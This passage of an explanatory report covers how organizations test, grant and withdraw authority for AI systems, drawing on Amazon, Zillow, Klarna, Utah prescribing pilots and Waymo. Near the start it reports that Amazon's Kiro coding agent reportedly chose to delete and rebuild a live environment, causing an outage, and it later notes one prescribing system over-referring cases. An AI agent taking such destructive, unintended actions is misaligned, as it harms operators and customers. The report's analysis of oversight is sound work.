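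### A coding agent with access to a live system

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said the interruption was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to track their spending. It then required a second person to review access to live systems.

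Amazon may be right about the permissions but wrong that AI was irrelevant. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but delegation decisions depend on how often a person would have done so, and one incident can't show that. It also doesn't show what Amazon had tested, or whether the agent's earlier successes had made anyone less careful. Perhaps nobody deliberately decided that the agent was reliable enough to delete things. If it inherited an engineer's permissions, the engineer gave it a much more dangerous task than intended. Amazon kept using the agent and took back only the ability to reach a live system on one person's authority.

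### How common reversals are

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies reverse themselves. Commonwealth Bank's reversal became public because a union contested it, and a company that quietly drops a chatbot after a month rarely makes the news. But lists of reversals also include some that were very small. Information Age, for example, describes Klarna as having rehired customer service staff it had replaced with chatbots, when the actual change was a pilot with two people.

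Surveys of executives suggest that regret is common. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, or about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if companies think they plan badly. A leader who regrets one dismissal out of fifty could give the same answer as one who regrets them all, and leaders with regrets may not have hired anyone back.

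Payroll records are better evidence of what companies did. Visier, which sells workforce analytics, studied 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found in 2025 that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. This figure covers layoffs of every kind, and some rehiring would happen without AI. It misses companies that hire different people for the old jobs, promote from within, as Ford did, or cancel the cuts before anyone leaves, as Commonwealth Bank did. It therefore doesn't measure how often companies mistakenly handed work to AI, but it suggests that most dismissed workers are probably not getting their old jobs back.

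### Mistakes and worthwhile trials

A reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. If a company can only find out how well a system works by using it, it has to accept some failures to find the systems that succeed.

Suppose a department handles the $50 task 12,000 times a year. The manager thinks a new system has a one-in-five chance of erring on 5% of cases, and otherwise errs on 20%. Compared with using a person, the good system saves $3.90 a case and the bad one loses $3.60, so delegating to an untested system loses $2.10 a case on average. A trial on the first 1,000 cases therefore costs an average of $2,100. If the system is good, the department saves $3.90 on each of the other 11,000 cases, which is worth $8,580 after allowing for the one-in-five chance. The trial gains $6,480 on average, although four out of five such trials end in a reversal.

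This assumes that staff stop costing money when the trial starts and come back for free if it fails. The result changes a lot under other assumptions:

| How the department runs the trial | Average gain over the year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cases; staff leave and return at no cost | $6,480 |
| 1,000 cases; staff leave and replacing them costs $10,000 | −$1,520 |
| 1,000 cases; staff stay on with nothing else to do | $480 |
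| 200 cases; staff stay on with nothing else to do | $7,584 |

A short trial while the staff are still there works best. Two hundred cases are enough here if somebody checks every one, because the good system would make about 10 errors and the bad one about 40, and chance would rarely make one look like the other. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one would take far longer. The trial would cost even less if the staff had other useful work to do during it.

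This defense fits some of these companies better than others. Klarna's experience looks most like a worthwhile trial, since the company kept a system that apparently saves money and changed course on human support at little cost. Zillow could reasonably buy some houses to test whether it could price them. But it takes months to learn what a house will sell for, and in its last full quarter Zillow bought three times as many houses as it sold, so much of the money was at risk before the results came in.

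The trial argument is weakest for Commonwealth Bank. Without dismissing anyone, the bank could have waited a few months and checked its own phone records to see whether calls were falling. ITPro also concludes that companies should try AI but wait before starting redundancies. Ford's case could fit either reading, because too little is known about its original decision.

A trial can also be worthwhile for a company and bad for everyone else, since customers who receive wrong answers don't benefit from what the company learns. The calculation includes the full $50 cost of each error, but a company that pays only a fifth of that will run trials for too long and check them too little.

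### What makes a reversal expensive

The biggest avoidable harm is usually the loss of people who know the work. A company can't quickly replace someone who remembers why a part failed in three earlier models. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that many of Ford's veterans left before the company could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools. Their departure therefore made the tools worse and the tools' failures harder to repair. Former employees may also have found other jobs, or may not trust an employer that dismissed them.

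Klarna reduced its workforce mostly by not replacing people who left, which is easier to reverse than layoffs. It also used outsourced agents, whom a company can add or cut more easily than its own employees. But the people who choose to leave may be the ones with the most valuable knowledge, and outsourced agents may never acquire it.

Hiring people can't undo some of the actions an AI system takes. Zillow had to sell thousands of houses regardless of what it did with its pricing software, and a system that an AI agent deletes stays down until someone rebuilds it. The loss in such cases depends on how much the AI could do before people saw the first results, so limiting how many houses Zillow could buy or what the agent had permission to do would have helped more than keeping extra staff.

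Public commitments make a decision harder to reverse for the person who made them. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students who learned that a division of a company was failing gave it more money if they had chosen to invest in it themselves. An executive who has told investors that AI can do a department's work faces the same temptation and also has a reputation to protect. Such commitments don't always prevent a reversal. Siemiatkowski said in February 2025 that AI could already do all human jobs, but three months later he admitted to lower quality. It probably helped that he could present the change as an investment in service and keep the assistant. At Commonwealth Bank, managers backed down only after staff had challenged their figures and a union had brought a case. Many companies have no union to do this, and if their executives would rather keep a bad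 system than admit a mistake, the system will stay in place and look like a success.

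## Testing an AI system before it is given a new task

Commonwealth Bank and Zillow could both have checked their forecasts before acting on them at full scale. A deployment gate makes this kind of check compulsory. It is a condition that an AI system must be shown to meet before an organization gives it a task or more authority over one.

A gate for a new task could work like this:

1. Define the task, including which cases the system will handle and what counts as an error.
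2. Estimate the costs and set the break-even error rate.
3. Choose the size of the test and draw that many cases from the work the system would really get.
4. Have the system and the current staff handle the same cases, and have someone mark the answers without knowing which are which.
5. Approve the system only if the results show, at a chosen level of confidence, that its error rate is below the limit.
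6. Record the limit, the results, the exact version of the system and the name of the person who decided.

An organization has to set the highest error rate it will accept before it sees the test results. A manager who wants the savings and has already seen an error rate of 15% can usually find a reason to think that errors are less serious than they seemed.

If a manager leaves customers' losses out of the cost of an error, the error limit will be too high and a bad system can pass the test. Someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should therefore estimate that cost. Recording who made the decision makes it harder to blame a reviewer later.

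*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure, developed at the AI data company Scale AI, that tests an agent together with the people who review its work. The organization uses some of its test cases to choose a rule for which outputs people will review, then tests that rule, unchanged, on the remaining cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range, not just the average, reaches the target. If it fails, the organization may not adjust the rule and try again on the same cases.

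### Why the test must be of the next job

An AI system's record on its current job gives no evidence about the parts of the new job that the current one doesn't involve. A vendor's test has the same weakness if it measures something other than what the customer needs.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where the AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays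 but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had not miscalculated when it tested its tool. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting what clinicians already suspect, but a hospital needs a warning before they suspect it. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

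Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's second version, from 2022, is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its alert threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts, so Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

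A public benchmark may also have a faulty answer key. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a customer service benchmark but had to discard 24 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. An airline that chose a refund agent by its score on all 50 tasks would have based its choice partly on errors in the test.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy improved much more than reliability over that period. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, and many did worse when the request was reworded, though most coped well with broken tools. A test for a new task should therefore use requests as customers write them and repeat some of the runs.

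The researchers suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. A consistency score can't replace a limit on errors, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. But if two agents err on 5% of cases, the one that always fails on the same kind of case is more useful, since staff can learn to handle those cases themselves.

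### How many cases a test needs

If a system errs on a fraction p of cases and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The $50 task, with its limit of 12.8%, needs 22 cases without an error, and the $5,000 task, with a limit of 2.1%, needs about 140. Every error in the test raises the number:

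| Errors in the test | Cases needed for a 12.8% limit | Cases needed for a 2.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | about 140 |
| 1 | 36 | about 225 |
| 2 | 47 | about 300 |

At other limits on the failure rate, each failure also raises the number of trials needed. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

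These numbers hold only if the organization fixes the size of the test in advance. Suppose a team plans 22 cases, sees one error and extends the test to 36. A system with an error rate exactly at the 12.8% limit then has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team instead runs the original 22-case test on ten versions that are no better, each with fresh cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

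A very small test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 5% is well worth using on the $50 task, but it has only a 32% chance of getting 22 cases in a row right. If the test instead has 100 cases and allows up to seven errors, that system passes 87% of the time, and a system at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

The task where an error costs $5,000 needs a far larger test. A test that approves a system with a true error rate of 1% about four times in five needs around 800 cases, with up to ten errors allowed. Having staff do the same 800 cases at $6 each would cost $4,800, less than the cost of one error.

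The limit on the $5,000 task is almost the same as the staff's error rate, so a company can't set that limit without measuring how often its staff are wrong.

### Rare errors and related cases

Some errors are too rare for any sample of practical size to rule out. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), showing that an error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without that error.

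Suppose the system with a 5% error rate on the $50 task also causes a $100,000 loss in one case in 2,000. That adds $50 to the average cost of a case, far more than the $3.90 the system saves. A test of 100 cases has a 95% chance of including no such loss. To show that these losses are rare enough for the savings to cover them, the company would need to test about 77,000 cases without seeing one.

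Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%.

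Kaur recommends tests that a dangerous system would probably fail and a safe one would probably pass. If a dangerous system would fail a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single pass is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% example. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and few real tests will separate systems so cleanly. A company could still give a refund system forged receipts, contradictory orders and missing records instead of waiting for them to turn up. Such tests show what can go wrong but not how often, so the company also needs the ordinary sample. If it still can't rule out a ruinous error, it should prevent the system from taking that action or leave the task to people.

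Related cases also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a company tests an invoice reader on 140 invoices, ten from each of 14 suppliers, and the system can read either all of a supplier's invoices or none of them, depending on the layout. The test contains only 14 independent cases, and a perfect result shows only that the system will fail on fewer than about 19% of suppliers. Chatrath and colleagues say the analysis should account for such groups, whether they are customers, patients or sites. They also warn against counting repeated runs of one case as new cases.

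### Running the system without letting it act

An organization can test a system on a realistic sample of cases by running it in what engineers call shadow mode. Staff handle every case as usual, the system handles the same cases, and someone compares the results. The organization doesn't act on the system's answers, so no customer receives a wrong one. The cases arrive in their real proportions, including odd ones that nobody would have thought to put in a test, which avoids the inflated results that come from pilots on easy cases.

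Staff must decide each case before they see the system's answer, or they may simply agree with it. When the two disagree, an expert has to determine who was right. If staff err on 2% of cases and the system on 5%, they will disagree on about 7%, or around 55 cases in a run of 800. The expert should also check some of the cases where they agree, because both answers may be wrong.

Shadow mode is less useful when the system's actions would change what happens next. If a chatbot would have asked a customer a different question from the one actually asked, nobody learns what the customer would have replied. Zillow could have calculated offers for thousands of houses without making them, but it would not have learned which owners would accept. Tasks like these need a simulation or a small live trial.

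Silent testing can also be impractical. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so they used the new version for alerts and ran only the old one in the background. The new alerts may have made the model look more accurate by prompting clinicians to order more tests and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify sepsis. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

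### Letting the system handle only some cases

A system that fails the test for a whole task may pass it for part of the task, such as the cases where it reports high confidence. For example, the system that errs on 5% of the $5,000 cases might report high confidence on 80% of them, and err on 1% of those but 21% of the rest.

| Who handles the cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| The system handles all of them | $250.60 |
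| People handle all of them | $106.00 |
| The system handles the confident cases and people the rest | $61.80 |

This assumes that people err on 2% of cases in both groups. But cases that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If people err on 1% of the confident cases and 6% of the others, the split costs $101.80 a case and saves only $4.20. A company should therefore compare the system with its staff on the cases the system would keep, not on the whole task.

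Dividing work between an AI system and human reviewers works only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the system that needs more human review. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and didn't test any, so the percentages could be quite different in a real hospital.

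The confidence threshold also needs a margin because a system can do well on a test by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined the obvious method of picking the lowest threshold at which the system was accurate enough in the test. This method failed to keep errors within the promised rate in 147 of 190 evaluations. In those evaluations, errors exceeded the promised rate 29% to 48% of the time on average. A rule with a statistical margin reduced that to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but automated 51 to 165 fewer decisions per thousand.

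Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they updated in August 2026, developed a way to find the best split from a single experiment. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw x, the probability that a statement was true according to GPT-4o, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% really were true. Simply following the AI gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). The experiment measured V(x), the share of people who were right after seeing x. To get the most answers right, an organization should automate the cases where

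max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by just following the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements on a new group of people:

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
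| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI for confident cases, people without AI for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI for confident cases, people who saw its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

The split did best, and showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made no clear difference. In cases where the AI was confident, people did worse than it did, mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. This fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at knowing which cases they would get right.

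Because V describes people rather than the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the best split for a newer model without another experiment. This assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model it comes from. When the AI is GPT-5.6 Sol (a leading model in mid-2026) with web search, the share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. The split would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, which gets 86.4% right. At $6 a case, people would be worth using only where an error costs more than roughly $200.

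Sol may also be more accurate than its score indicates. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key. If the rest are similar, its true error rate is nearer 5% than 14%, and it would clearly pass on the $50 task instead of narrowly failing. However, 20 is a small sample, and some of the answers marked right may have been wrong.

If people do see a system's confidence, the accuracy of that information affects how well they use the system's advice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles and then showed them advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. When the labels were well calibrated (high for right answers and low for wrong ones), the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage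 points. When the labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong answers labeled high and reject right answers labeled low.

The 20 points are probably more than a real system could achieve. The calibrated labels were never misleading, whereas even a well-calibrated real system is wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. But the experiment gives a good reason to test a system's confidence ratings on the new task before showing them to staff.

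### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the version tested. Chatrath and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the model, its tools or the kind of case it handles. If only the consequences of an error change, the organization can recalculate the limit and use the old results.

A small drop in accuracy can matter when the limit on errors is strict. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model's accuracy fell from 97.5% in the original sample to 96.5% on new items. That drop was enough to make the model miss the promised 99% accuracy in 30% of trials, even under the strictest rule for setting the confidence threshold.

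A newer model can be better on average and still worse at a particular job. Running the old and new models on the same cases makes this easy to see, because staff only need to examine the cases where the answers differ. The organization should also add fresh cases each time, since people who adjust a system after every test will gradually fit it to the old ones. It should also keep a few people who can still do the task, so that it can compare the system's work with theirs.

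### When models change faster than tests

Testing a model can be worthwhile even if a better one will arrive before the test is finished. Most of the work is in defining the task, agreeing on the right answers and estimating how much harm an error would do, and the organization can reuse much of that work for the next model. A department with 1,000 cases a month also needs only about three days to see 100 cases and less than a month to see 800. An automatic test on stored cases may take only hours.

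The value of waiting depends on the stakes. If that department delays a good system for a month on the $50 task, it loses $3,900. If it adopts a system with a 5% error rate on the $5,000 task without testing it, it loses about $145,000 that month. When errors are cheap and easy to reverse, a short live trial can replace most of the testing before adoption, and demanding 95% confidence may cost more than it saves. An organization that already has a tested system can keep using it while testing the new one, so it loses only the difference in value between the two.

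Organizations should also retest after rejecting a system, and the record of the rejection should include a date for the next test. Models are improving quickly, so a system that fails in March may have a successor that passes by September.

The objection is much stronger when errors take months to appear, as they did with Zillow's houses. By the time the results are in, the vendor may have replaced the tested version and withdrawn it. Testing on old cases with known outcomes helps if the model's training data didn't include those outcomes, but it can't show how customers will respond to the system. An organization can negotiate for longer access to each version, or limit how much the system handles until the first results arrive.

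## Granting authority in stages and withdrawing it

Once a system passes its test, an organization can grant it authority in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to expand what the system may do without approval. A refund system might first draft decisions for staff to approve, then pay refunds under $50 by itself, then refunds under $200. For each stage, the organization should decide in advance what the system may do, what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, and what would return the system to an earlier one.

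### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face.

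The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the system to less serious acne and to treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops". A patient can stop using the wrong cream, so an error usually does little harm. The more harmful errors are likely to involve patients the hard stops should have excluded.

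Nolla's account of the stages, as KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) report it, differs from the state's:

| Stage | Nolla's account | The state's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards for about 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, weekly |
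| 3 | Physicians review a weekly sample | Auditors review at least 10% each month |

The state also sets conditions for leaving the first stage. Physicians must have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must have missed no hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". Nolla must then apply to advance. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the account in which the stage ends at 100 patients, because 100 patients would produce hundreds of cases only if many of those patients needed more than one prescription.

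The signed contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), confines Nolla to the services in its proposal and requires every party to sign any change. These limits matter because Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL he hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Success with acne would be weak evidence of competence at those tasks. The contract also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, so the company will probably bear a larger share of the losses from its errors.

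### What 100 patients can show

If physicians find nothing wrong with the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, Nolla could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its system errs on fewer than about 3% of such patients. That is well below the 12.8% limit in the earlier example, where an error costs $50, but above the 2.1% limit that applies if an error costs $5,000.

The same 100 patients would barely test the hard stops. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant and the system misses half of those pregnancies, it still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 applicants without missing one. Nolla could learn more by inventing 100 pregnant applicants, some of whom mention the pregnancy only in passing, and checking that the system refuses them all.

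A perfect record would also be a little suspicious. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%, so a clean run might mean that the physicians had stopped looking closely. If they notice only half of the errors, 100 clean cases put an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate, rather than 3%. Using two physicians should help, but the same recommendation may sway both of them.

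Agreement rates also measure only how often the system decides as physicians do, so they don't show whether patients get better. The American College of Physicians objected to an earlier Utah pilot, arguing in part that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. Nolla's weekly check-ins provide some evidence about outcomes, because patients whose skin isn't improving go to a clinician.

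### Patient counts and error rates

A patient count alone is a poor trigger for moving to the next stage, because good and bad systems will both reach it. A measured rate is also unreliable if the company can act on it after only a few cases. The table gives the chance that a system will leave the first stage under different rules.

| Rule for advancing | Physicians really agree 90% of the time | Physicians really agree 96% of the time |
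|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, whatever the results | 100% | 100% |
| At least 95% agreement over 20 patients | 39% | 81% |
| At least 95% agreement over 100 patients | 6% | 79% |
| At least 95% agreement over 500 patients | under 0.1% | 89% |

A rule that combines a minimum number of cases with a limit on errors works much better than either alone. But even if Nolla's system were as good as Nolla says, it would fail a 100-patient test about one time in five. If it did, the company could keep requiring physicians' approval while it collected more cases, though it should fix the size of the new test beforehand.

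Utah has already had to tighten its requirements for giving an AI system more authority to renew existing prescriptions. Its pilot with the system's maker, Doctronic, started with the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physicians would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review them afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% a month. The agreement listed benchmarks, such as agreement with physicians, but set no passing scores. It also covered nearly 200 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have tested each drug about once on average. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance to the next stage. It has also removed two drugs, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

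Rates need careful definitions too. Human Progress reports that in Doctronic's early results, at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the renewals the system recommended. If the two judged independently, each would have to agree only about 83% of the time to produce that figure. Physicians probably object to many of the same cases, so each physician's actual rate is likely higher, but requiring both to agree would be a much stricter standard.

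The reviewing physicians also worked with Doctronic. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that law professor Michelle Mello welcomed the pilot's safeguards but found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

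### How doctors in training gain independence

In slides prepared for its medical board, the State of Utah describes state monitoring of such systems as a "digital residency", a reference to the supervised specialty training that doctors do after medical school.

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed granting trainees independence one task at a time. He called these tasks, such as admitting a patient to hospital or managing an uncomplicated birth, entrustable professional activities. For each activity, a trainee typically moves through five levels: watching, acting with a supervisor in the room, acting with a supervisor on call, acting alone, and supervising others. A resident who admits patients alone may still need a supervisor in the room to deliver a baby. This guards against the Peter Principle, because skill at one activity doesn't give a trainee authority over another.

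There is little evidence that granting authority in stages protects patients. A study of American pediatric residents by Schumacher and colleagues (2020) found that many finished training without reaching the level for unsupervised practice on some activities. Most residencies last a fixed number of years, so trainees can advance on schedule even when they are rated as not ready. An AI system might similarly be given more authority after handling a set number of patients, even if it isn't ready.

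Ratings may also predict little about later performance. In *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes* (2023), Kendrick and colleagues compared the final-year ratings of 701 surgical residents with the results of 12,400 operations they performed in their first two years of practice. Complications and deaths were no more common among the patients of lower-rated surgeons. These ratings came from a related scheme that scores general competencies, not individual activities. Hospitals may also have given lower-rated surgeons easier cases or more help, which is itself a form of staged authority.

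More supervision does not necessarily reduce errors. Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomized trial at a Boston hospital in which senior doctors either joined residents on their daily rounds of existing patients or did not. The error rate was about 15% lower when the senior doctors joined, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance, and the residents spoke up less.

Residents can usually tell a supervisor when a task is beyond their ability, and supervisors take this into account when deciding whom to trust. An organization has to test whether an AI system will do the same. Doctronic's system erred toward caution. It referred 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewing physicians judged 31% of those referrals unnecessary.

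### Levels of autonomy

Many schemes for dividing authority between people and machines derive from a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. Nolla's first stage corresponds to level 5 and its second roughly to level 7.

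*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) adapts this idea to office teams. Each delegated task has a tier of autonomy, with measurable criteria for moving up or down, and each output has a named human owner. Bara describes an "adoption paradox" in which better AI makes the checks harder to justify and the consequences of skipping them worse. That is true only if teams keep giving the system increasingly dangerous work. If the task stays the same and the error rate falls, the team should check less. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in the field.

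The Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues is more general, and covers delegation from people to agents, between agents, and from agents to people. The delegator decides how detailed the request should be, how much freedom to allow over subtasks, and whether monitoring should be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Fixed checks can work when conditions are stable, but uncertain work needs a way to call in a person at short notice. Irreversible actions need tighter control.

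Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. In a long chain of agents, each may pass on a slightly wrong request because it breaks no rule. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous. These ideas are sensible for designing stages, but the framework is a proposal, and an organization would still have to choose its own error limits.

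### Waymo and the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nobody in the car to approve each maneuver, so it controls risk largely by limiting where its cars can go. It carried passengers on city streets for years, then tried freeway rides with its own employees before opening them to the public in November 2025.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

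A good record in the city isn't enough to show that self-driving cars are ready for freeways, because errors do more harm at high speed and a car whose software can't handle a situation can't safely stop in a fast lane. California withdrew permission only for the part of the task where the fault had appeared, as Utah did when it removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

### Whether gates cost more than they save

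Delaying a grant of authority can injure people. Fortune also reports that, by Waymo's analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. If those drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, a figure chosen for illustration, Waymo's cars avoided about 660 crashes. Those crashes would have happened under a rule that kept the cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organization RAND estimated that allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would usually save far more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

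But Waymo earned its record while expanding gradually, and its cars drove mostly in places where it already had reason to trust them, so the 82% does not show how they would have done without those limits. The figure is also an average, and a car that is much safer than a person overall can still have a dangerous fault. Carscoops reported that by the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them.

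A bad failure can also end a whole service. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise, and the driverless car dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding video. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year, which ended the service's risks but also any benefits it might have delivered.

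Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be bad and how quickly a test can reveal it. Compared with human drivers, a freeway service might have 82% fewer injury crashes or three times as many. At the same illustrative rate, the good version avoids about 2.5 crashes per million miles and the bad one adds six. If testing takes as long as people would need to notice the problem on the road, a pause prevents more crashes than it causes only if the chance that the system is bad exceeds 29%. If testing takes a quarter as long, the threshold falls to about 9%.

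A short trial can provide enough evidence about common harms. If Waymo's rides average five miles, its cars cover about 2.5 million miles a week. Comparable drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes over that distance, and a service that avoids 82% of them would have one or two. A limited freeway service would take longer to cover as many miles, but probably not years.

Deaths are different because they take so many miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo would take about two years to drive that far at its pace. Regulators who don't want to wait that long, or to learn from deaths, have to act on warning signs such as cars entering a closed road. The objection to gates is therefore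 strong against broad bans on a system with a good record, but much weaker against California's narrow ban.

### Taking authority back

Before an organization becomes attached to the savings from an AI system, it should decide what will trigger a withdrawal of the system's authority. Some events are serious enough to trigger withdrawal on their own. In Utah's care pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must immediately go back to approving every prescription.

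A gradual decline is harder to spot. Suppose a company checks 100 cases a month from a system that normally errs on 1% of them, and wants to know if the rate rises to 5%:

| Errors in the month's sample that trigger withdrawal | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Decline caught in the first month | Decline caught within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 63% | 88% | 99% |
| 4 or more | 20% | 74% | 93% |
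| 5 or more | 4% | 56% | 81% |

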